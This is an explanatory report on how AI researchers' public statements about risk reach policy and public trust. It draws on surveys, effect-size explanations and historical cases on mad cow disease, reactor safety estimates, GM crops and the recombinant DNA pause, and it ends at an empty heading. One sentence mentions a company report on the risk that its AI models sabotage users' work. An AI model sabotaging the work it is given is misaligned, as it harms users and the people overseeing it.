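# How AI researchers' public communication about risk shapes policy and public trust

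## Who speaks about AI risk, to whom, and how words can reach policy

Public communication about AI risk is what people who build, study or test artificial intelligence tell everyone else about the harm it could do. Some talk mainly about present harms, which AI already causes or is about to cause, such as fraud, bias, disinformation and job loss. Others talk about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. For years they argued about both mostly among themselves. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, they began to argue in newspapers, parliaments and social media as well. Since then, researchers have warned, reassured, forecast, signed letters, resigned and testified before a mass audience. What they say might change public opinion, trust in the field or the rules that governments adopt, and it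 might change one of these without changing the others.

### The speakers

Four kinds of people speak as AI researchers: university scientists, such as Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal; technical staff at AI companies; company heads who speak as experts, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic; and staff at independent evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. A company head has seen unpublished results that a professor has not, but also has far more money at stake. People trust a source less when they perceive a financial motive, according to *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017), a research review by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States.

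Surveys usually define "AI experts" differently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarises work by the Pew Research Center, which counted people living in the United States who had written for or presented at an AI-related conference in 2023 or 2024 and who said their work related to AI. A doctoral student with one conference paper on image recognition would qualify, but a company head who had done neither would not. So the experts in a survey and the people in the news can be two nearly separate groups.

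### The forms

AI workers and experts also speak collectively, through open letters, surveys and scientific assessments. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. More than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). An open letter shows how many people endorsed a text, but not how many read it and declined to sign. An expert survey comes closer to showing how many don't share a view. Pew questioned 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024, and 73% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. In a scientific assessment, which takes longer, a panel reviews the published evidence and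 sets out where its members agree and disagree, as Bengio and an international group did in the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025.

Companies also publish risk reports on their own models. In October 2025, Anthropic issued a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage their users' work. These reports can draw on evidence that nobody outside the company has, but the company decides how much of it to publish.

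Individuals use the remaining forms. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a public warning about the race between AI companies. Bengio testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, alongside Amodei and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In a podcast interview in July 2026, Altman said that the world might have to pace AI development, and Axios then repeated the remark to a wider audience in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing writers on existential risk, published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Interviewees have less control over their message than book authors do, because other people choose which of their remarks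 to repeat.

### Three routes from a statement to a rule

A statement affects the law only if someone with the power to make rules acts on it. It can reach that person through the press and public opinion, direct advice, or interest groups that adopt it.

The press matters because few people ever meet a scientist. Americans learn about science and scientists mainly from news reports, films and television, according to *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*. A forecast can spread a long way by this route. In 2025 Amodei predicted that by about 2030 half of the office jobs that people take at the start of a career could be gone because of AI, and King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) put the share of the UK public who agree at nearly six in ten. (Agreeing with a prediction in a survey is weaker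 than having heard it and changed one's mind, so the figure shows fertile ground more than it shows influence.)

Whether politicians then follow the public is less clear. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about 4.9 million public Twitter messages on AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from members of Congress, using statistical models to test whether one group's attention predicted the other's later on. Public attention predicted attention in Congress only when people discussed AI in general or as a source of economic innovation. When they discussed ethical and social harms, the subject of most warnings, the public had no special influence. Schiff cautions that such methods provide little evidence of cause. The data also end three years before ChatGPT and cover only discussion, not legislation. Huamani reported that Coxon's posts reached more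 than 100 million people overnight and drew a promise of legislation from Senator Bernie Sanders, but a promised bill is still far from becoming law. A warning can fail to become policy in the newsroom, when politicians choose which worries to repeat, or when they vote.

Researchers can advise policymakers directly, without going through the public, by briefing a legislator, sitting on a committee, or writing to an agency. The political scientist Adam Zelizer tested briefings in a state legislature in the American South, and described the design in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills, met about 75 legislators, and briefed each of them on four bills picked at random. Because the selection was random, any difference in support between briefed and unbriefed legislators beyond what chance would explain can be attributed to the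 briefings. The Niskanen Center presents the experiment as grounds for optimism about lawmakers. However, the briefings covered state bills in general and had the backing of a caucus of fellow legislators, so lawmakers may be less receptive to an outside scientist warning about AI.

US federal agencies generally publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone, and must consider them before issuing the final version. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI proposals and requests for information from ten agencies, and counted the sources each one cited. Among comments of equal length, those from universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses, and about eight times as many research articles. Researchers do, then, get evidence to agencies, but it may not change the rules. Tran and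 colleagues describe an analysis by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that the binding text did not change in roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. Love's explanation is that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court.

Even success on this route is hard to recognise. Officials who understand the science may still give it little weight compared with values and interests, and the National Academies consider it almost impossible to show that a particular encounter with evidence led to a particular decision. They suggest the more modest test of whether officials received the information, understood it, and discussed it in a formal process.

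Organised interests are companies, trade associations, unions and campaign groups that lobby governments professionally. They can keep a warning on the agenda for years after newspapers drop it, but they choose the warnings that suit them. A long-standing concern is regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to their own benefit. Tran and colleagues found little sign that businesses do this by flooding agencies with technical evidence, since their comments cite less of it than most others do. But they add that the AI industry has an enormous advantage in the media, lobbying and congressional testimony. They also cite Yew and Judge, who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms. A sincere warning may therefore support a rule its author never wanted.

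Groups with rival interests can also weaken each other's messages. In July 2026 one open letter defended open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Willison (2026) recounts that Anthropic did not sign it, that three days later the company published its own position warning of cyberattacks and biological attacks, and that "Pacing the Frontier" followed later that month. An official who read all three would have learned mainly that the industry disagreed.

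### Four outcomes that people confuse

Reports that a warning "worked" often don't say what it changed. Concern about AI is the expectation that it will do harm. Trust in AI is the belief that its output is reliable. Trust in AI researchers is a judgement about people, and most definitions of trust the National Academies reviewed include integrity, dependability and competence. Support for a policy is a preference about what the government should do.

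Two American sources cover all four. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,397 adults, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, and compares the results with those of an April 2025 poll. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025), Walter, Ophir and colleagues asked national samples to rate AI scientists from 1 to 5.

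| Outcome | Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about AI | AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Trust in AI | I can trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | about the same (April 2025) | 21% (March 2026) | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Trust in AI researchers | AI scientists are trustworthy (1 to 5) | 2.99 (February 2024) | 2.97 (February 2025) | Walter and colleagues |
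| Support for a policy | The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) | Quinnipiac University Poll |

Concern rose by eleven points while trust in AI's output did not change. Over the same eleven months, the share of Americans who use AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51%, so many people rely on a tool they say they distrust. A group can also be both more concerned about AI and more trusting of it. Among people who told Quinnipiac University Poll that they know a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned and 25% trusted its information most or almost all of the time, compared with 31% and 12% of those who said they know hardly anything.

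In a 2025 survey by Walter and colleagues, Americans rated AI scientists slightly lower on competence than scientists in general (3.65 against 3.91). The gap in trustworthiness was more than twice as wide (2.97 against 3.56).

Public opinion on a specific decision about AI can change while people's general outlook on AI stays the same or even shifts in the opposite direction. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys, one in February and March 2026 and one in June and July, with 1,241 people answering both. Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to affect the country badly fell from 42% to 39%, a change that could be due to chance. People can also want regulation without trusting the government to regulate well. According to Stanford HAI, only 31% of Americans trust their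 government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure in any country surveyed, yet more Americans fear that federal rules will not go far enough (41%) than fear they will go too far (27%).

### The deficit model and its rival

The habit of treating these outcomes as one thing rests on the deficit model, the assumption that people distrust or oppose a technology because they lack knowledge, and that information will change their minds. Scientists still reason this way. The biotechnology researchers whose interviews appear in *Safe and Sound?* attribute the public's critical view of their field partly to ignorance. People who warn about AI can make the same assumption in reverse and suppose that the public would be alarmed if it knew more. The National Academies find the link between knowledge and attitudes weak at best. The alternative is two-way dialogue, in which scientists listen as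 well as explain, because they need to learn what people value. This usually takes the form of a public engagement exercise, an organised process in which members of the public discuss a technology and give views meant to inform a decision. When people object, a believer in the deficit model explains again more clearly, while a believer in dialogue asks what the objection is and accepts that the plan may have to change.

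### Four tests of governance

A warning can lead to a bad law. Older controversies over nuclear power, genetics and food safety ran for decades, long enough to judge their results using four governance tests.

- Did the rules come in time, before serious harm or before an industry had grown too large to redirect?
- Did they fit the risk, restraining what was dangerous without banning what later proved harmless?
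- Did they last, surviving changes of government and new evidence, or adapting to them by design?
- Did they leave the responsible institutions trusted, so that people would believe the next warning or the next reassurance?

A country can pass some of these tests and fail others, and passing one can make another harder to pass. Officials who act early have little evidence, so their rules are more likely to fit poorly. Fit can also be judged only in hindsight, because it depends on facts that nobody had when the rule was written. It is too soon to apply the third test to most AI rules.

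### How to read the numbers

Experiments on communication usually show one group a message, show another group something else, and compare average answers. The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Suppose support for a policy runs from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5. An effect of d = 0.12 is then a shift of 0.18 of a point. Another way to picture it is to draw one person at random from each group, over and over. With no effect, the person from group A scores higher in 50 of 100 pairs. With d = 0.12 it is about 53, with d = 0.5 about 64, and with d = 0.8 about 71. (These figures assume bell-shaped answers with equal spread in both groups. The formula is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.)

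An effect of 0.12 is too small to notice by talking to a few people from each group, but it can still matter in politics. If a message with that effect reached everyone, support for a policy backed by half the public would rise to nearly 55%. That estimate is generous, because most experiments measure opinion minutes after people see the message, with no opponent responding.

A correlation, r, describes how closely two measurements go together, from −1 through 0 to 1. Squaring it gives the share of variation in one that the other accounts for. In the two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, people's answers in spring about how AI would affect the country correlated at 0.64 with their answers in summer. The earlier answers therefore account for about 41% of the variation in the later ones, and the rest reflects changes of mind and careless answering. Some studies give the squared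 figure, written R². Walter and colleagues report that political ideology explained 31% of the variation in how Americans see climate science, and 2% for AI science in 2025. As correlations those would be about 0.56 and 0.14, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. "Explained" here means that ideology helps predict people's opinions. Politics may have shaped those opinions, or something else may have shaped both politics and opinions.

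## When reassurance damaged governance: mad cow disease, nuclear power and GM crops

British ministers said for years that beef was safe. American nuclear regulators said that reactors posed far less risk than most of the dangers people already lived with, and European officials expected their licensing rules to settle any worries about genetically modified (GM) food. In each case the reassurance failed and the institutions behind it lost credibility. But the reassurances differed in accuracy. The ministers were wrong about beef, the regulators claimed more precision than they had, and GM food has so far proved as safe to eat as its promoters expected. Comparing the three cases helps to separate the damage done by a false reassurance from the damage done by how officials gave it. None of the cases involved AI, so any lessons for AI are inferences.

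### Mad cow disease in Britain

In November 1986 British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease that cattle were catching from feed made partly from other cattle. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef. The agriculture minister Nick Brown later told the House of Commons that ministers had known since 24 February 1988 that some civil servants were worried about human health, and had not told the public (Hansard, 2001).

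The government asked scientists for advice, and a working party under the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood reported in February 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health. It added that the implications would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong. Ministers had already banned the suspect feed, and in November 1989 they banned the use in human food of brain, spinal cord and other cattle organs likely to carry the infection. Their policy therefore took account of a possible risk to people when there was little evidence of one.

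In May 1990 vets announced that a pet cat had died of a disease similar to mad cow disease (BSE), which suggested that BSE could cross from one species to another. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded by offering his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras, and the Chief Medical Officer, Sir Donald Acheson, announced that everyone could eat beef safely. As late as December 1995 the Prime Minister, John Major, told the Commons that there was no scientific evidence that BSE could pass to humans. The lack of evidence offered little reassurance, because diseases of this kind can take a decade or more to produce symptoms, and few people would have fallen ill by then even if beef had been infecting them all along.

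On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the Commons that the government's advisory committee had found a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease, in ten people. He said the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 ban on infected organs. A week later the European Union banned exports of British beef. The new disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

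Lord Phillips, a senior judge, then led a public inquiry that took 30 months and filled 16 volumes, as The Independent reported. He concluded in October 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials had believed the risk was remote, and they were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. Phillips called their campaign of reassurance a mistake and found that the public felt betrayed when the government reversed its position.

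Phillips found fault with the scientific advisers as well as with ministers and officials. Ministers and officials cited Southwood's report for years as if it had settled the matter, and left out its warning. But the advisers had also softened their own words. Phillips recommended that an advisory committee "should not water down its formulated assessment of risk" to avoid public alarm, and according to The Independent he found that this had happened repeatedly. Southwood's group, for instance, advised manufacturers to keep certain organs out of baby food but did not properly explain why adults could go on eating them.

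By 1990, the claim that beef was safe meant, at best, that it was safe if slaughterhouses removed the dangerous organs. Phillips found that some official statements left out this condition, so people took them to mean that BSE could not infect humans at all.

The deaths alone would surely have damaged trust somewhat, and nobody can know how the public would have reacted in 1996 if ministers had been franker. But people felt betrayed by what ministers had said, and a government that had spent six years describing the risk as small and uncertain would have had less to retract.

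Brown, a Labour minister describing a Conservative government's record, put more weight on poor enforcement. He told the Commons that Phillips had found significant failures to enforce the safety measures, made worse by a political desire for deregulation. The reassurance partly caused these failures, because slaughterhouse workers who had heard for years that beef was safe had little reason to take extra care with spinal cords. Phillips found that the government had not told the people responsible for carrying out the precautions that human lives might depend on them.

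Farming interests may also be to blame, since a single ministry both promoted agriculture and protected consumers. Phillips rejected the charge that the ministry had favoured producers over consumers, though some scholars think he was too generous.

Britain's record on the four governance tests is mixed. The controls came years before proof of human infection, but too late for people who had eaten infected beef in the 1980s. They fitted the danger well, because they targeted the feed that spread the disease and the organs that carried it. They also lasted, and ministers tightened them after 1996. Britain clearly failed the test of trust. The government created the Food Standards Agency in response to the crisis, and Just Food, a trade publication, credited the new agency with giving the independent, straightforward advice that had been missing. In 2001, after a foot-and-mouth epidemic, the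 government abolished the agriculture ministry.

### Nuclear power and the one-in-five-billion estimate

Ministers talked about BSE mostly in words. American nuclear officials used numbers, which look more candid, and they ran into similar trouble.

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, began a study of how likely reactors were to have serious accidents. Congress wanted the study while deciding whether to extend a law that limits what nuclear companies pay after an accident. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the work. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a history from the American Nuclear Society, quotes Stephen Hanauer, a senior safety adviser at the commission, as wondering, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

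Rasmussen's team could not count past disasters, because there had been almost none, so they calculated the odds of one from the odds of the smaller failures that could lead to it. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and follows each way the accident could develop as safety systems work or fail. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works back through the broken valves, failed pumps and human errors that could cause it. Analysts then combine the probabilities. Suppose two backup pumps each fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million times. But if one failure in ten comes from something that disables both, such as a fire or a shared maintenance mistake, both fail about once in 10,000 times, so overlooking even this small share of failures makes the estimate a hundred times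 too low.

In October 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the final version of the *Reactor Safety Study*, often called WASH-1400. Its separate executive summary compared the risk from reactors with the risks from everyday and freak accidents. It put an American's yearly chance of dying at about 1 in 4,000 from motor vehicles, 1 in 2 million from lightning and 1 in 5 billion from a reactor accident. It also estimated that 100 reactors would cause an accident killing 1,000 people about once in a million years, as often as a meteorite would kill that many.

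These comparisons counted deaths soon after an accident but left out cancer deaths years later. They also gave single figures where the evidence supported only wide ranges. In its press release, the NRC repeated the one-in-five-billion figure and called the study a realistic assessment.

Government reviewers had already raised doubts. In the AEC's *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974), the commission's regulatory staff asked Rasmussen to explain and justify the methods and numbers in his draft more fully. The Environmental Protection Agency worried about misuse of the results and told the NRC to tightly control their use.

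After Congressman Morris Udall complained, especially about the summary, the NRC appointed an outside review group in July 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group included Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who had criticised the study, and a member from the electricity industry's research institute, so neither side could easily dismiss it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the study greatly understated the margins of error, partly because data were scarce and nobody could quantify shared causes of failure. They also found that Rasmussen's staff had sometimes ignored or evaded sound criticism, although according to the press release the staff had carefully considered all 1,800 pages of comments.

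Lewis and his colleagues judged the summary more harshly. Lewis told the NRC that it was a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, that it did not summarize the report, and that it should never have been attached to a technical study. He and his colleagues still praised the underlying method as the best available and the study as a substantial advance.

The NRC accepted all of this. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement on 18 January 1979 in which the commissioners withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said they did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. But they supported wider use of the method in regulation. They also told their staff to send the Lewis report to everyone known to have received the original report, and to include it with any copy of the summary they handed out in future.

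Those distinctions did not reach the public clearly. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a national television programme broadcast days later, told viewers that the government had admitted that some of the reassurance it had been "peddling" was unfounded. The NRC had to explain to a correspondent that it had accepted the Lewis report without withdrawing support for the study as a whole.

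On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the policy statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a valve that had stuck open. The operators misread their instruments and shut down most of the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The main report had treated small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, but the summary compared reactor risks with those from meteorites instead.

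The accident does not show that the one-in-five-billion figure was wrong. It released little radiation, and most studies of people living nearby have found no clear rise in deaths. Rasmussen's team had also estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. American power reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by then, so the estimate implied about a 1 in 40 chance of a meltdown so early. One meltdown at those odds is reason to doubt the estimate, but it doesn't disprove it. The industry's research institute argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the study's results were probably too pessimistic and, if too optimistic, were off by a factor of less than four. If the institute was right, the NRC had damaged its standing by overstating the certainty of a conclusion that a more modest report could have supported.

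The summary had little to do with the collapse in reactor building that people often blame on Three Mile Island. Even before the accident, American utilities' orders had fallen from about 40 reactors in 1973 to two in 1978, as construction costs and interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. The accident also frightened people far more than any dispute over a summary could. But the summary did give opponents proof that the regulator had oversold its case, and it discredited risk assessment, a useful method that had been used badly. Many of the NRC's engineers avoided the method until investigators of Three Mile Island urged them to take it up.

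The regulator therefore acted too late, correcting the summary after more than three years and making its largest changes to operator training only after the accident. Its rules before 1979 also fitted the risk badly, because they concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe and the accident began with a stuck valve. The NRC still uses the method, however, and calls it one of its most powerful tools. On trust, the commission had at least withdrawn its endorsement before the accident. It would presumably have been much more embarrassed if it had still been promoting the comparison with meteorites on 28 March.

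### GM crops in Europe

Europe regulated GM crops early. By 1990 it required official approval before anyone could test them in fields or sell them, and industry and the European Commission hoped that these rules would prevent public opposition. But a fierce controversy followed the arrival of the first shiploads of American GM soya and maize in 1996, the year Britain announced that BSE had probably killed people. The EU approved no new GM products after April 1998, and in June 1999 its environment ministers established a de facto moratorium, a halt to approvals that no law formally imposed. Supermarkets promised to keep GM ingredients out of their own brands.

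*Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001), usually known as PABE, investigated what had gone wrong. The researchers ran 55 focus groups in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom between September 1998 and October 1999. They also interviewed officials, companies and campaigners about what they believed the public thought, and compared their answers with what the focus groups said.

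The focus groups contradicted or qualified ten widespread beliefs about the public. These included the deficit model and the beliefs that people demanded zero risk, that they were simply for or against the technology, that sensational media had misled them, and that BSE had destroyed their trust in regulators. Consumer and environmental groups held some of these beliefs too.

The participants did know little about genetic modification, but most of their objections did not depend on that lack of knowledge. A better explanation of how scientists insert a gene would not have answered their questions. They asked why anyone needed GM food, who would profit, who had decided to develop it, and why nobody had told them before it reached the shops. They also wanted to know whether regulators were strong enough to stand up to large companies, and who would be held responsible if something went wrong.

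They relied most on their memory of how institutions had behaved before. They saw BSE as typical of official conduct and could name other examples. They also took it for granted that science could not predict every effect of a new technology, and they found officials' denial of this untrustworthy. Whether admitting uncertainty raises trust is a separate question that needs experiments to answer.

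Fifty-five group discussions can show how people reason, but not how common that reasoning is. The researchers also started from the view that officials' usual way of framing such research was part of the problem, which may have made the researchers more receptive to criticism of institutions. A larger survey from November 1999 suggests a simpler explanation. According to *Biotechnology and the European public* (2000), Europeans had turned further against GM food but still supported medical and environmental uses of biotechnology, and were generally unwilling to accept risks where they saw no real benefit or had moral objections. Early GM crops helped farmers control weeds and insects but had almost no benefit for shoppers.

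The two explanations can both be true, because a shopper who sees no benefit has no reason to take a company's word about the risk. Marris and colleagues also found that people preferred medical uses, but their participants gave further reasons, such as better testing and clearer information.

Organised campaigns probably mattered too, though perhaps not by changing what people thought. The focus groups made much the same arguments in all five countries, whether or not the national debate was heated, and these arguments hardly changed as the controversy grew in Britain and France. Public attitudes alone therefore cannot explain why the fight was so much fiercer in some places. Campaign groups such as Greenpeace, competition between supermarkets and national politics are more likely explanations, as they turned widespread unease into a reason for ministers to act.

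American exporters suspected protectionism. The United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization, where a panel ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe. Trade interests may have made the moratorium easier to tolerate, but they don't explain it well, since European biotechnology companies also lost business and the Commission wanted approvals to resume.

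#### The case against the warnings

Defenders of GM food can reply that the officials were right. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that foods from GM crops were less safe than conventional ones. That finding covers the crops then on sale and leaves open questions about farming, such as weeds developing resistance to weedkiller. But it counts strongly against warnings that the food would make people ill.

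Warnings also did damage. In 2002, when nearly three million Zambians were short of food, President Levy Mwanawasa refused American maize that might be genetically modified and called it poison. Fear of losing exports to Europe played a part in such decisions across southern Africa. Other food aid reached Zambia, and nobody has shown convincingly how many people the refusal harmed. But the government turned away food that Americans ate every day because it believed in a danger that the evidence did not support. European researchers and companies also lost years of work on crops that might have been useful.

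These consequences weaken any general rule that warning about a risk is more responsible than reassuring people. The officials still communicated badly, because the people in the focus groups had mostly not asked whether the food was poisonous. Even a true answer to that question left their other questions unanswered. The British government tried a broader conversation in the GM Nation? debate of 2003, but by then the controversy was entrenched.

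The GM rules came early, so they passed the first of the four governance tests, but they did badly on the other three. The moratorium fitted the risk poorly because it held up products whether or not there was evidence against them. The 1990 approval system did not last, and the EU replaced it, resumed approvals in 2004, and in 2015 let each country ban cultivation for reasons other than safety. Trust suffered on all sides. Marris and colleagues report that both promoters and critics remained dissatisfied after years of inquiries and consultations.

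### Practices the cases share

Officials in all three cases acted on untested assumptions about the public, with British ministers expecting panic and European officials expecting ignorance. People in the focus groups were comfortable with the idea of risk and suspicious of anyone who denied it. A speaker who hides uncertainty to keep such an audience calm may create the distrust they hoped to prevent.

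Qualifications also disappeared between technical documents and public statements. Ministers left Southwood's warning that he might be wrong out of their speeches, and a press release on the reactor study gave a single number without the study's wide margins of error. The experts who wrote the originals could have objected, and some had helped with the shortening. Anyone who writes a risk assessment can make the main qualification harder to cut by putting it in the same sentence as the conclusion.

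In the two best-documented cases, internal doubts became public late. Civil servants worried about BSE eight years before the public heard that it had probably killed people, and regulatory staff questioned the reactor study a year before its publication. When such doubts emerge after an accident or a death, they look like a cover-up even if nobody lied, as Phillips found in the BSE case.

Speakers also answered narrower questions than the ones people cared about. They discussed whether beef was safe without addressing whether slaughterhouses were following the rules, and they gave the odds of sudden death from a reactor accident but left out cancer and abandoned homes. The GM case suggests that answering the narrow question correctly does not make up for leaving out the rest.

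Marris and colleagues list what institutions would have to do to regain trust, including admitting past errors, explaining how they allowed for uncertainty, showing how they weighed competing interests, and punishing mismanagement heavily. They drew this list from what people said in the groups and did not test whether these steps would restore trust. They argue that institutions would have to behave this way consistently, over many years and across different technologies, so a better communication strategy would not be enough on its own.

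## When scientists warned early: recombinant DNA, embryo research and mirror bacteria

In the BSE and reactor cases, officials kept their doubts private until events exposed them. Researchers have sometimes raised a possible danger in public, or responded to public unease about their work, before anyone was harmed. Molecular biologists did this in the 1970s over recombinant DNA, British embryologists in the 1980s over research on human embryos, and synthetic biologists in 2024 over mirror bacteria. The recombinant DNA and embryo research cases led to rules that have lasted for decades, while it is too early to judge the mirror bacteria case. People remember such cases partly because they went well, so the cases show how early warnings can succeed but not how often they do.

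### The recombinant DNA pause

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *E. coli*. When she described the plan at a summer course, one of her teachers, Robert Pollack, telephoned her supervisor, the biochemist Paul Berg, to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that an escaped strain could spread cancer genes among people. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment that autumn, according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. (Donald Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health, or NIH, the main US funder of medical research, when it wrote the rules that followed. He knew the events closely but was not a neutral judge of them.)

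Over the next two years other laboratories found easier ways to cut and join DNA, and scientists at a conference in June 1973 asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy gave the job to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a one-page letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They also asked the director of the NIH to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

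The signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause might end some worthwhile research. They included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the leading method, so the group was asking for a sacrifice its own members would share. Scientists everywhere observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

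About 150 scientists from 13 countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the moratorium. They disagreed sharply. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the moratorium, now wanted to resume work without the detailed restrictions that one working group proposed. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described what might happen if a laboratory worker fell ill, and one of them suggested that the Secretary of Labor might write the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to agree on something themselves. Only four or five people voted against the final statement.

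Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed that precautions should match the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. At the lowest, workers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. At the highest, they went through airlocks and showered on the way out, and the exhaust air was filtered or burned. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. The statement ruled out a few experiments, such as copying genes for toxins, as too dangerous for the time being. The organisers wanted strict rules at first and expected to revise them, because experience might show that many of the hazards were smaller than they feared.

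The day after the meeting ended, the new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. Full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976, less than two years after the letter. The NIH began to relax them at the end of 1978. By then scientists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ, and had found that bacteria lack the machinery to use most animal genes in their natural form.

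### The Cambridge review board

On the day the NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a crowded hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments. Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned of a creation that might destroy its creator. At a second hearing in July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on those experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council later extended the moratorium.

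The council also wanted a review board and left the city manager, James Sullivan, to choose its members. In a letter to the council, published by the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained why he had rejected two obvious designs. He thought that on a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also decided against a panel of scientists, because the dispute had started among scientists and most of them had already made up their minds. He instead appointed nine residents, including a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor who ran a business, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor. According to Cambridge Day, none of them had done biological research.

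The board met twice a week for four months and ran itself like a jury, hearing arguments from both sides. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and 25 hours of deliberation. Members could hire their own consultants and request reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT. They concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

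On 7 February 1977 the council turned most of their recommendations into law by nine votes to none, with Vellucci in favour. Under the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), laboratories had to write safety manuals, train all their staff, and check whether the bacteria they used were surviving in the people who handled them. The council banned the most hazardous class of experiments outright. Offenders faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. The ordinance also covered every experiment in the city, while the NIH had power only over laboratories that took federal money. (The National Library of Medicine's history states that none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s became law, which overlooks Cambridge.)

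Laypeople who had time, staff and access to both sides reached almost the same answer as the scientists, which is evidence against the fear that an uninformed public will ban whatever it does not understand. The move from 5–4 to 9–0 is the best sign that the process helped settle the dispute. But the board doesn't deserve all the credit, because researchers were also running street stalls and showing councillors around their laboratories during those months. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the ordinance evidently did not drive the research away. A version of the ordinance the city posted in 2022 still ties the work to the NIH guidelines.

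### What Asilomar left out

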